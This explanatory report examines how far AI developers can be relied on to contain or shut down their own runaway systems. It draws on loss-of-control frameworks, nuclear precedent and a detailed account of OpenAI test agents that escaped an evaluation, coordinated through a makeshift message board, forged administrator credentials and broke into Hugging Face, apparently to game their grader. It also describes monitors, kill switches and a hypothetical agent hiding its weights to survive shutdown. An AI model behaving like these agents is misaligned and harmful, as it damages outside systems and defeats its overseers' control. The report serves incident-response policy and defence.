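# Relying on an AI developer to help contain or shut down its own dangerous system

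## What a developer can do when its system is out of control

An AI developer is the organisation that trains an AI system. It normally holds the system's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run), along with logs of what the system has done and records of its training. Developers also turn these models into agents, which act through tools such as a web browser or a command line, often for hours without a person steering them. An agent may escape the environment its developer meant it to stay in and break into other people's computers, as agents that OpenAI was testing did to the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. The victims, and any government that steps in, will want to know what the agent was trying to do, which passwords it has and how to stop it. The developer's engineers can probably answer fastest.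 But their company also let the agent out, and it may face lawsuits and new regulation if all the facts come out, or lose a product if someone orders a drastic shutdown. Its advice therefore comes from an interested party, though responders who decline it may spend days rediscovering what the engineers already knew.

### What counts as losing control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a consensus review of the research by a large group of experts, uses "loss of control" only for scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". An agent that misbehaves for a few hours until someone ends the process would not meet this definition.

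Other definitions set a lower bar and differ on whose control matters. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) places the threshold where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* looks instead at whether the operator, the party running the system, can still prevent, constrain or reverse unwanted outcomes. The difference matters here because a cloud company or network operator may still be able to cut off a system that its developer can't control, and any plan to contain the system without the developer depends on that ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts cases where people passively cede control to AI systems, a slow dependence that gives an emergency team very little to respond to.

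With so much variation, it helps to treat loss of control as a matter of degree. An AI policy practitioner whom the researchers behind *Signals in the Noise* (2026) interviewed called the term "poorly defined to date", and the paper points out that a chatbot slipping past a guardrail technically qualifies. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) offers the most usable scale. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive the people testing them, reviewed 130 works, drew 12 concrete scenarios from them, and placed each scenario by its severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). Three degrees came out of this:

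- Deviation: some harm or inconvenience, relatively easy to contain, and below the level of economic damage at which US agencies speak of a national-level event.
- Bounded loss of control: great damage, difficult but possible to contain, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control: maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the example.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who wrote the full report, warn that none of these boundaries is exact.

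A developer can do nothing about strict loss of control, where regaining control is impossible. Gruetzemacher (2026) acknowledges this in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* and concludes that only prevention is useful in such cases. He also describes a mild class of incidents that developers are "trivially able to arrest" without outside help. The argument over the developer's role is therefore mostly about bounded loss of control and about mild incidents that harm outsiders, who may not want to leave the response to the company that harmed them.

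People responding to an incident have to judge its severity while it is still happening. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that the industry's safety frameworks contain no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so a developer that calls an event minor may well handle it alone. How easy an incident is to contain also depends on who is containing it. An incident that the developer could end with one command might be long and expensive for everybody else, so its severity depends partly on whether the developer cooperates.

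### The stages of a response

Gruetzemacher divides the work into detection, verification, containment, neutralisation and recovery. These stages closely follow the ones that NIST, the US standards agency, published for ordinary computer break-ins. NIST's sequence also has a final stage of post-incident work, which this report calls investigation.

Somani and colleagues report that detecting a problem currently depends on tests before release and monitoring by the developers themselves, with little independent validation. The Institute for Security and Technology proposes warning levels from 0 to 5 to make the signs easier to interpret. At level 1 the signs appear only in research settings, at level 3 several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern, and at level 5 corrective measures no longer work. The scale describes the general state of the risk, though, and a duty officer could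 not use it alone to decide what to do about a particular agent during an incident.

The developer can help verify whether the alarm is real, which means first ruling out ordinary explanations. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026), a forum post presented as an early-stage proposal, lists several: the model may have repeated something from its training data, its output may fail outside the test environment, or faulty logging may make it look as if the model evaded monitoring. Checking any of these takes logs and training records, which the developer has.

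Containment means stopping the system from acting further or spreading. Gruetzemacher allows for the system to survive this stage, as long as it can no longer operate freely. The methods range from isolating a single machine to measures against networks, data centres and power supplies. He distinguishes two styles of containment. Accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow, call for circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs that engineers install in advance and can reset quickly, like the halts that stop trading when share prices collapse. A system that actively resists control calls for deliberate, escalating steps that stay in place until someone has verified that the danger is over. An installed circuit-breaker can trip without the developer's cooperation, but an escalating response may last for days and keep raising questions that the developer is best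 placed to answer. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if the system has gained significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

The next step, neutralisation, ensures that the contained system cannot start again once the restrictions are lifted. Gruetzemacher writes that lifting them too early "resets the clock" to the conditions before containment. Recovery then restores the services that the incident or the response disrupted. He suggests running computers in a diagnostic "safe mode" until checks are complete. Investigation comes last and establishes what happened and what to change. It depends on what responders do in the first few hours, so Xiyue wants them to secure the logs and record the exact model version before anyone settles on an explanation.

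This list omits shutdown because responders may use it at several of these stages. Shutdown means ending every running copy of the system, and people easily confuse it with containment and neutralisation. If an agent is running on three rented servers, blocking their network traffic contains it, because the agent keeps running but cannot reach anything else. Ending the process on all three servers shuts it down, but its files remain, and a scheduled job or a careless engineer could restart it. To neutralise it, responders have to find every copy of the files, cancel the accounts and passwords the agent collected, and remove any programs it left on other people's machines.

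Gruetzemacher gives a more extreme hypothetical, in which a hostile agent splits its weights across many household devices and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When restrictions appear to be easing, the program reassembles the agent. Such an agent would run very slowly, and no one has seen anything like it, but the example shows how a complete shutdown could fail to neutralise a system. Neutralising a system also does not always require a shutdown. In an accident among many agents, disabling the mechanism they use to coordinate may be enough. One reason not to rush a shutdown is that ending a process discards its working memory, which investigators may want.

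A developer's announcement that it has "shut the system down" is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. Engineers can confirm a shutdown on their own machines in minutes, but it is much harder to show that no copy, stolen password or leftover program exists anywhere else. Much of the evidence for that is in the developer's own logs.

### Five kinds of help

A developer can help in at least five ways. It can supply information about how it trained the model, which tools the model had and how the model behaved in earlier tests. It can let outsiders read the logs, question the model or examine the weights. This access would include the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, which developers usually keep private. The developer can also take technical action, such as ending processes or cancelling credentials. It can make or share in the decision on what to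 do, including how much disruption to bystanders is acceptable. Afterwards, it can explain what happened and why.

An authority can accept some kinds of help from a developer and refuse others, as an invented case shows. An agent built by a company called Alder escapes from a test and starts running on the servers of a regional hosting firm, which also run a hospital's appointment system. The national cyber agency takes charge. It asks Alder for a list of every password the agent has used, has two of its own analysts examine the raw logs, and has Alder's engineers cancel the agent's accounts while the analysts watch. Alder recommends leaving the servers online for another day so that it can study the agent. The agency refuses, moves the hospital's system elsewhere and shuts the servers down. It then asks an outside investigator to write the public report, with Alder as a witness. The agency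 has accepted information, access and technical action from Alder, but has not let it decide when to shut down the servers or write the final account. Alder could also have been selective. If it had handed over the password list but withheld the logs as trade secrets, the agency would have had to take its word that the list was complete.

The separation is never complete. If everything the agency knows about the agent comes from Alder, then Alder has shaped the decision without formally making it. Xiyue proposes that experts diagnose and accountable officials decide, on the grounds that legal authority, economic cost and civil liberties are not technical matters. Xiyue also notes that the developer has the fastest access to the evidence but strong incentives to reach a conclusion hastily, and therefore calls for an independent evaluator with secure access to that evidence. Without this evaluator,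 officials would be choosing among options the developer had framed.

### Where the weights are

How much the developer can offer also depends on who holds the model's weights and whose machines are running it.

A developer has the most control when the model runs only on the developer's own machines. It can end processes, cut network connections, withdraw the agent's tools, change the model or delete the weights, and it has the logs. Outsiders can do little to the model itself except try to cut the building's power or network. Even then, the developer can act only on its own equipment. Gruetzemacher imagines an agent in a data centre that spreads malicious software across global networks before its developer notices and terminates it. Terminating the agent does not undo the damage to those networks.

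A developer has less control when a cloud company serves its model to customers. Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, rents out models from many developers. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud business, the models sit in accounts that Amazon's own staff own and operate, and the developers cannot access those accounts. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* adds that Amazon does not pass customers' inputs or the models' outputs to the developers. The developer therefore cannot itself shut down a copy running on Bedrock or see a record of what the copy did. It can ask Amazon to act, rely on whatever its contract allows, and supply a corrected model. *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 framework from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) for restricting or withdrawing models already in use, recommends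 that developers keep control over access to their models and agree beforehand with downstream users that such corrections are allowed.

Once someone has stolen a model's weights, or an agent has copied its own weights elsewhere, the developer cannot switch off the copy. Whoever owns the computers it runs on can, if anyone can find those computers. The developer can still cancel any of its own credentials that the copy is using, and responders can study the original and test countermeasures on it. The developer may also have built in identifying behaviours or patterns that help investigators recognise the copy, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes making such marks survive modification as an open problem. The report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It cites a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity,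 copied what the researchers had presented as its own weights to new servers.

When a model is open-weight, its developer has published the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them. Hosting platforms can take the files down, which hinders casual users but does not stop a determined user who has kept a copy. The developer can publish a fix but cannot make anyone install it. It also cannot see logs from other people's machines, and its knowledge of the model may be partly out of date if users have retrained it. However, outsiders need the developer less because they can examine the weights themselves. They may still lack the training data and the records of how the model came to behave as it does, which developers often withhold.

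The more open a model is, the less the developer can do directly and the more its help consists of information. An incident can also move from one of these situations to another. Gruetzemacher describes a narrow "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable system has begun to operate independently but has not yet built up spare copies and still depends on computers that responders can identify. If the developer runs those computers, responders who spend an hour arguing over who is in charge could lose their only working way to shut the system down.

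### Three views of the developer's part

Views on how far to rely on the developer fall roughly into three groups. The first is that the developer should lead the response, because it knows the system best and can act soonest. The second is that the developer should supply information, access and technical work, while someone else commands the response and checks what the developer says. The third is that containment should work even if the developer is unwilling, unable or unfit to help, so that its cooperation is helpful but not necessary.

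## How the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was contained

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their closed test environment, picked up passwords that other people had exposed online, and broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, apparently to get a better score. Hugging Face removed them from its systems within days, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI began stopping the agents themselves on 19 July but didn't realise until the next day that they had attacked Hugging Face. Neither company reported that a government agency directed any of the response.

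The fullest source for OpenAI's side is its technical report, published on 26 August 2026, which traces the trouble back to the spring.

### The signals that OpenAI missed

In May, OpenAI was training several experimental models on tasks that each agent was meant to do alone and, in many cases, offline. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because a file was missing or out of reach. Agents stuck on these tasks found that they could write files to Artifactory, a server set up to supply them with software packages. On 12 May, one of them left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. Others found the notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. By 26 May, agents had also worked out how to reach the internet through it.

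Around that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. OpenAI does not name the team or say whom it told. This was nearly eight weeks before the company understood what its agents had done to Hugging Face. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, by Metz and Stone, treated the team's discovery as the main news in the document.

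The next sign came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which answer. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They also found that the agents were using the package server as an improvised message board and a way into the network. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

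They had much of the diagnosis right but seem to have missed that agents had obtained administrator rights on the server the day before. Two days later, the agents ran commands of their own on it. OpenAI gives no reason for the on-call advice. One possible reason is that staff expect to see hacking in a hacking test, so they take a good deal of alarming behaviour to be normal.

Late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server and crashed it. The next day, responders investigating the outage found an account that should not have existed and add-ons that let the agents run commands. This time they acted within hours, taking the server offline, keeping a copy of its storage for investigation and revoking the agents' credentials. By 6 July they had a rebuilt server running with the known weakness fixed, and OpenAI had reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

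The rebuild also wiped the message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the technical report. The leaders in charge of the July response did not realize that the board existed or understand why it mattered. Yet one team had seen it in May, and the responders on 27 June had described it correctly, eight days before the server was taken down.

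OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached the public internet again. By that afternoon the agents had a new message board, which they wrote in folder names because the old method no longer worked. The model behind most of this activity had been in training while the first board was up, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of its workarounds. Although the engineers had repaired the server, the model still tended to use such workarounds. Gruetzemacher warns against this mistake of lifting restrictions before anyone has neutralised the system.

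These few days are a fair, if small, test of a developer-led response. OpenAI had the logs, the machines and the authority to stop anything, and no outsider interfered, but it kept its agents off the internet for less than three days. A better-informed response team might have done better with the same powers, but the information the team lacked was already inside the company. OpenAI has since adopted a rule that responders should pause an activity if they cannot dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes.

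OpenAI concedes most of this. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but uses "should" instead of "could" in the blog post of the same day.

### Hugging Face contains an attack of unknown origin

The agents first got into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Few organisations could assemble a response team in that time, let alone identify the attacker and ask for help.

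Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, gives the date of detection only as "earlier this week". Software that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected several signals and flagged the break-in. The company also announced that serious alerts would now reach a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

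Hugging Face then closed the two flaws the agents had used to get in, removed the programs they had left behind and rebuilt the affected machines. It cancelled and replaced the stolen credentials, and began replacing others as a precaution. The company hired outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement. It used an open-weight model on its own computers to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, and estimates that this took hours instead of the days the usual methods would have taken.

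Hugging Face did all of this without knowing where the agents came from. It thought the attacker's software looked like a security research tool, which was a good guess. It suggested that the model behind it was either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had broken or an open-weight model without safeguards. It was actually an unreleased model in its developer's test environment.

Because Hugging Face did not know the source of the intrusion, it had to assume a hostile attacker with unknown aims, and it recommended that its users replace their access tokens and check their accounts for strange activity. A call from OpenAI on 13 July might have narrowed the search considerably. Hugging Face was still able to contain the attack on its own systems without this information, because closing a flaw or cancelling a password works against any intruder.

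OpenAI confirmed this part of the story on 21 July in a statement titled *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026). In it, OpenAI credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on Hugging Face's own infrastructure before the two companies' teams made contact. There is little reason to doubt this, since it makes OpenAI look slow.

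Hugging Face could not reach the source of the intrusion. The agents had planted small programs on its servers, but the models that sent instructions to those programs ran on OpenAI's machines, so they carried on after Hugging Face removed the programs. On 13 July, as the intrusion into Hugging Face was ending, agents stole a signing key from OpenAI's rebuilt package server and used it to forge administrator credentials. OpenAI lists no alert about this until 19 July. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had dealt with the intruder, nobody at either company knew that the same agents, or others like them, still had free access to a server inside OpenAI.

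### How OpenAI found its own agents

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the break-in as a customer, to find out whether the attacker had touched any of OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual requests linked to the package server. The alert had no visible connection to Hugging Face. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the chain of events that led to the intrusion. OpenAI therefore discovered its part in the intrusion by luck, because its agents had also attacked its own network. Otherwise, it might have continued for some time to believe it was only a concerned customer.

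OpenAI writes that it stopped the ExploitGym runs "shortly after" it investigated the alert. Its table of events shows that responders began stopping them at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud storage service, took full control of one of the underlying machines and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning. Five and a half hours is a respectable time for investigating an ambiguous alert about a human intruder, but these agents had moved through several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours.

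The clean-up continued through the first hours of 20 July. Responders shut down six pods (bundles of running software) the models had created, disabled 311 repositories the agents had been using as a message board, and removed 22 administrator accounts the models had made for themselves. That day, OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research environment's outbound network access. It later removed the package server from that environment.

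Responders discovered the link to Hugging Face during the same clean-up. The agents had been keeping files in an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The responders found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials, because the intruder it had announced on 16 July had stolen them. It had also found the same storage account and the address of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

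The programmer Simon Willison built a timeline of the attack from a talk that OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. According to his *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been. OpenAI's written account is narrower. It says that Hugging Face had replaced "two of the credentials", but not how many the responders had found or whether any of the others still worked. If any did, OpenAI's call closed a gap that Hugging Face had not seen. Otherwise, the call helped to identify the source of the attack but did not protect anything at Hugging Face.

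Each company had evidence that it could not interpret alone. OpenAI had someone else's passwords in its agents' files, and Hugging Face had an OpenAI server's address in its records, though OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face found it. The companies connected the two pieces of evidence in a single exchange on 20 July. They had already been in contact on 17 July and could in principle have made the connection then, if either had known what to ask. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

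### Shutting down the model

The agents ran on two models. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, did most of the work. OpenAI had trained it to be unusually persistent. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI sells a version of it.

OpenAI had stopped the test runs on 19 and 20 July, but other copies of the research model and its relatives were still in use elsewhere in the company. OpenAI gives three dates for shutting them down:

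- By 23 July, staff had reported every workload that used the model's family as shut down, and OpenAI had locked down the corresponding weights.
- On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference (the ordinary running of a model) for the research model and for models derived from it.
- On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which it had overlooked. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model from some point in its training, and this one had seen little use.

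If every workload had ended by 23 July, it is hard to see what remained to stop on the 25th. The derived models may explain part of the discrepancy, or the reports of 23 July may have been too optimistic. The third date, 29 July, is more awkward because OpenAI had told the public the day before that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model. That may have been true of the one model it was describing, but on the 29th the company was still finding related models that were running.

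OpenAI quarantined the weights instead of deleting them. It moved the model family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from where researchers had kept them, and began changing the encryption keys. Investigators can therefore keep studying the model, but OpenAI could also run it again. OpenAI has kept that decision for itself, and it also wrote the restrictions on the environment, network access and monitoring that would apply.

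GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part in the intrusion, and OpenAI does not mention shutting it down. The commercial version was still available when the technical report came out. The company's explanation is that the tested versions ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. By its own measurements, the production setup can make this kind of break-in more than a hundred times less likely.

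Ending one model's runs would not have been enough. On 19 July, in a separate test, agents based on a different unreleased model came across the stolen key material and forging code that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server, and used them to make themselves administrators, as the earlier agents had. OpenAI does not make clear whether the later shutdown also covered this second model.

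This was the easiest setting for a developer to contain its models, because they ran on machines that OpenAI controlled and nothing in its account suggests that any agent copied the weights elsewhere. Even so, nine days passed between the discovery on 20 July and the shutdown of the last known checkpoint.

### What each company could do without the other

Only OpenAI could have ended the test runs, secured the weights or searched for forgotten checkpoints. An outside authority might have forced it to do so, but until 20 July no outsider knew that OpenAI was the company involved.

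OpenAI was also the only party in a good position to find the other victims. By 28 July, its review had found that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. The agents had used one of the four to relay traffic and stage files, another to store data, and had only read things in the other two. An account's owner has little reason to suspect anything when an agent logs in with a working password and only reads, so these people would probably never have found out if OpenAI had not checked its records and notified the services. The same records let OpenAI show JFrog how the agents had compromised the package server, so that JFrog could fix the product for its other customers.

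Hugging Face did not need OpenAI's help to protect itself. By the time the two companies compared their findings, it had fixed the vulnerabilities and reported the intrusion to the police.

Explaining the attack was more of a joint effort. The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's first disclosure as the victim's view, and OpenAI's as filling in what was missing. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its servers, but not that they were taking a test, so it had no way of guessing why they had come. It later traced part of the attack back towards its source. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline from 27 July, covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. According to the passage that the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent's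 Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered these actions from the agents' own logs on an outside server they had used as a base, and checked them against its platform records. The timeline begins only on 9 July, though, and the message board and missed warnings of the preceding weeks were on OpenAI's internal systems, where Hugging Face could not see them.

### What rests on OpenAI's word

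The days from 9 to 13 July are the best-documented part of the case because both companies kept records of them. Their accounts are not fully independent, since OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. But Hugging Face published its main findings on 16 July, before it knew that OpenAI was involved, and the later accounts agree with them.

The evidence is much thinner on either side of those days. The accounts of the sighting in May, the advice of 27 June and the handling of the July outage all come from OpenAI. So do the counts of pods, repositories and accounts, the hour at which responders began stopping the runs, and every date in the shutdown of the model family. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request, but Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*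 that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period begins on the day the evaluations resumed and ends six days before the alert that triggered OpenAI's response, so it excludes both the warnings OpenAI missed and the shutdown it carried out. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers and validate "key findings", but did not say which findings.

The missed signals are probably real, because a company gains little by inventing a warning that it ignored, and the main worry is that there were others. The shutdown claim deserves more caution, because OpenAI has a strong interest in people believing that the shutdown was complete, and outsiders can't confirm from public documents that no further checkpoint is running. OpenAI's claim that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the intrusion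 also deserves more caution, because OpenAI ran the test itself and already knew what to look for.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, also fairly complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. A reader can learn to the minute when an agent forged a credential, but not why a person on call on 27 June thought the run could continue, or what became of the observation in May. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents, so some of this may still come out.

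Neither company has corrected its original announcement. Hugging Face's disclosure still describes the model as unknown. OpenAI has added dated updates to the top of its 21 July statement but left the original text unchanged, including the explanation that the agents broke in to steal the answers to their test. By 26 August, OpenAI's explanation was that most of the agents already had answers, obtained by cheating, and kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had got them. The grader did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

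## The case for letting the developer lead the response

Only OpenAI could end the test runs behind the July intrusion, although it was slow to do so. People who want the developer to lead the response give more weight to that control than to the delay, because a slow developer can become faster. Putting a public agency in command, however good the agency, would add a step because it would still have to ask the developer's engineers to end the process.

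The extra step could cause a harmful delay. Before an agency can give a sensible order, the developer has to explain what the agent is, what it can reach and what will break if it stops. The July agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in about half a day, and an agency that needed an afternoon to convene and hear the briefing would have used much of that time.

Outsiders who can't see what a system is doing may also shut down more than necessary. Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), sorts AI incidents by observability (how well responders can follow the system's behaviour and the reasons for it) and controllability (how far they can limit the effects). Responders who have control but can't find the cause tend to take excessive countermeasures. An agency that can cut the power to a data centre but can't read an agent's logs is in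 roughly this position. The institute wrote its guide for organisations that use AI and takes no position on who should lead, but the developer usually has the most observability and controllability, at least while the model is on its own machines.

The last part of the argument is that a developer should stay responsible for its own system. If it expects a public body to take over whenever something goes badly wrong, it has less reason to pay for a night shift or build a reliable shutdown tool, and it can claim afterwards that it only followed orders. A developer that leads the response has neither excuse. This idea has a long history in nuclear safety.

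### The operator's duty in a nuclear emergency

The first principle in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), drawn up with several other international bodies, places the prime responsibility for safety on whoever is responsible for the facility. For a power plant, this is normally the licensee, the company with permission to run it. The licensee keeps this responsibility for the plant's lifetime and cannot delegate it. Designers and contractors have their own duties, but these don't reduce the licensee's. A company that runs a plant without a licence is still responsible for its safety.

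Under the second principle, governments must provide a legal framework and a regulator that is independent of the licensee and has enough authority, money and technical skill to do its job.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies the same division of labour to emergencies. Its incident response plan (NRC, 2005) sets out the roles it can take on as an accident gets worse. The NRC starts by monitoring the plant and making its own assessment. It may then inform other authorities, advise the operator, and arrange outside help if the operator asks for it. In rare cases it moves to "limited direction", in which its chairman formally orders the operator to take certain measures. Even then, the plant's staff continue to run it and make the other decisions. The NRC can take over and operate certain facilities itself, but only in extreme circumstances and after meeting significant preconditions.

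A later version of the NRC's *Incident Response Plan* keeps this policy, leaving the licensee with primary responsibility for limiting an accident and reserving orders for "rare and unusual circumstances". The NRC's *Backgrounder on Incident Response*, written for the public in 2023, also makes the operator responsible for returning the site to a safe condition, but notes that the chair can intervene.

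A nuclear regulator has good practical reasons to stay out of the control room. The plant's crew know its equipment and its quirks, including any recent repairs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission receives live safety data from every US power reactor, but reading a plant's instruments is a different skill from running it. A regulator that took the controls would also be checking its own decisions, so the public would lose the independent assessment it is there to provide.

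In the nuclear arrangement, however, the operator leads only the work inside the plant's boundary. Outside it, state and local governments decide whether people should evacuate or stay indoors, and the operator only makes recommendations. The operator must also notify the authorities promptly and keep them informed. The 2005 plan states that protecting the public "takes clear precedence over adverse publicity or limiting financial loss".

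If the same rules had applied in July, OpenAI's research servers would have been inside the boundary and Hugging Face's outside it. OpenAI would have led the effort to stop its agents, while a regulator watched the logs and kept the power to give orders. OpenAI would also have had a legal duty to report the escape, and no say over how Hugging Face protected itself. So the nuclear precedent supports letting a developer lead on its own machines under supervision, but not letting it run the entire response or decide for itself when to tell anyone.

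### Deployment corrections

The idea that AI developers should prepare for this role predates the July intrusion by several years. In 2023, Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams wrote the IAPS framework on what they call deployment corrections. Most work on dangerous models at the time was about testing them before release. The three researchers expected tests to miss some dangers, partly because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model after release, and they asked what a developer should do when that happens.

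They propose measures that a developer can combine. It can block particular users, limit how many requests people may send, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. A shutdown can mean withdrawing the model from sale, cutting power to the machines or destroying the model altogether. The smaller measures matter because a company with only an off switch will hesitate to use it. In one of their invented cases, a company relaxes its limit on hourly requests, and people soon use the model to run agents that attack a small country's government and steal trade secrets. In an emergency meeting authorized to do so, the company restores the limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. It lifts the limit again months later.

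Under the framework, developers should decide beforehand what evidence would trigger a correction, write down who may order one, and arrange substitutes for customers who can't do without the model. Some corrections should happen automatically because a person would respond too late, for example when an agent is copying its weights to an outside server. The researchers also suggest sharing the authority to stop a system, as Toyota does with the cord that lets any worker halt a production line. They leave developers to decide exactly how to divide this authority.

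The IAPS researchers were less confident that developers would use these powers. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but hardly anyone had come to depend on either. A model that runs inside thousands of other companies' products is much harder to withdraw, and customers may go to a less careful competitor. The researchers were sympathetic to a developer-led response in this early account, but these obstacles led them to think that developers might need regulatory oversight, industry standards or financial incentives to make them act.

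The framework also covers only released models that the developer still controls. The agents in July were running in internal tests, with no customers to inconvenience and fewer people watching.

### OpenAI's redesigned response

The plan that OpenAI published in August 2026 extends this kind of preparation to training and testing. When an agent misbehaves, the response should now go roughly as follows:

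1. Automated monitors read the agent's chain of thought and its actions, looking for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.
2. The monitors notify security and research staff, with a target of 30 minutes from when the worrying activity surfaces. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour.
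3. The people paged can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
4. If nobody answers the page within a short time, software ends the evaluation. OpenAI was still building this part in August.
5. Responders can halt a whole class of evaluations across the company, chosen by workload, type of agent or task. This tool was also still in development.

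OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. These procedures would shut a system down without waiting for a person.

On 19 July, the 30-minute rule would probably have led responders to pause the runs about five hours sooner, but only if someone had classed the first alert as severe. That might well not have happened, because nobody yet knew how far the agents had got.

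The rule also changes what the person on call has to prove. In June, responders correctly identified what the agents were doing and let the run continue. Under the new rule, the same diagnosis would be a reason to pause, because it would show that the alarm was real. Someone could still get around the rule by deciding that hacking in a hacking test isn't severe. OpenAI is writing a list of behaviours that must trigger escalation, including agents coordinating across separate runs without permission, which should leave less room for such decisions.

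The plan is vaguer about authority. OpenAI promises to specify which teams must join a response and who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart. The same list includes notifying affected outsiders, but only "where appropriate", a discretion that US nuclear operators do not have. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of its own safety leaders, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board have reviewed the changes. OpenAI calls the committee's oversight independent. The committee may well be independent of the engineers, but it is still part of the organisation that would lead the response.

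Other laboratories' procedures are harder to compare. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published more about how well its monitoring detects problems than about how it responds to them. According to Axios, its automated monitoring can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert staff. Anthropic tested this monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running ten trials. Half of the attacks got past it in every trial, and it reliably caught only eight. METR, the outside group that later examined the July agents, also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

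These attacks were presumably harder to spot than the noisy behaviour of the agents in July, and OpenAI's monitors may perform differently. But a developer can respond quickly only once it knows that something is wrong, so a 30-minute deadline doesn't help if its monitors fail to detect the problem.

### Fukushima

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan is a hard test of operator leadership. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out most of the plant's power, and three reactors melted down over the following days. The plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), led the work on site.

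The Japanese government responded fairly quickly on the first afternoon, given that it was already dealing with a huge earthquake, but officials in Tokyo could learn about the reactors only through TEPCO. *Emergency Responses Required and Taken by Governments and Other Bodies*, a chapter by the government-appointed committee that later investigated the accident, gives the timeline. The Nuclear Safety Commission heard at 15:59 that TEPCO had sent an emergency notification, and the Prime Minister's office had an emergency response office running by 16:36.

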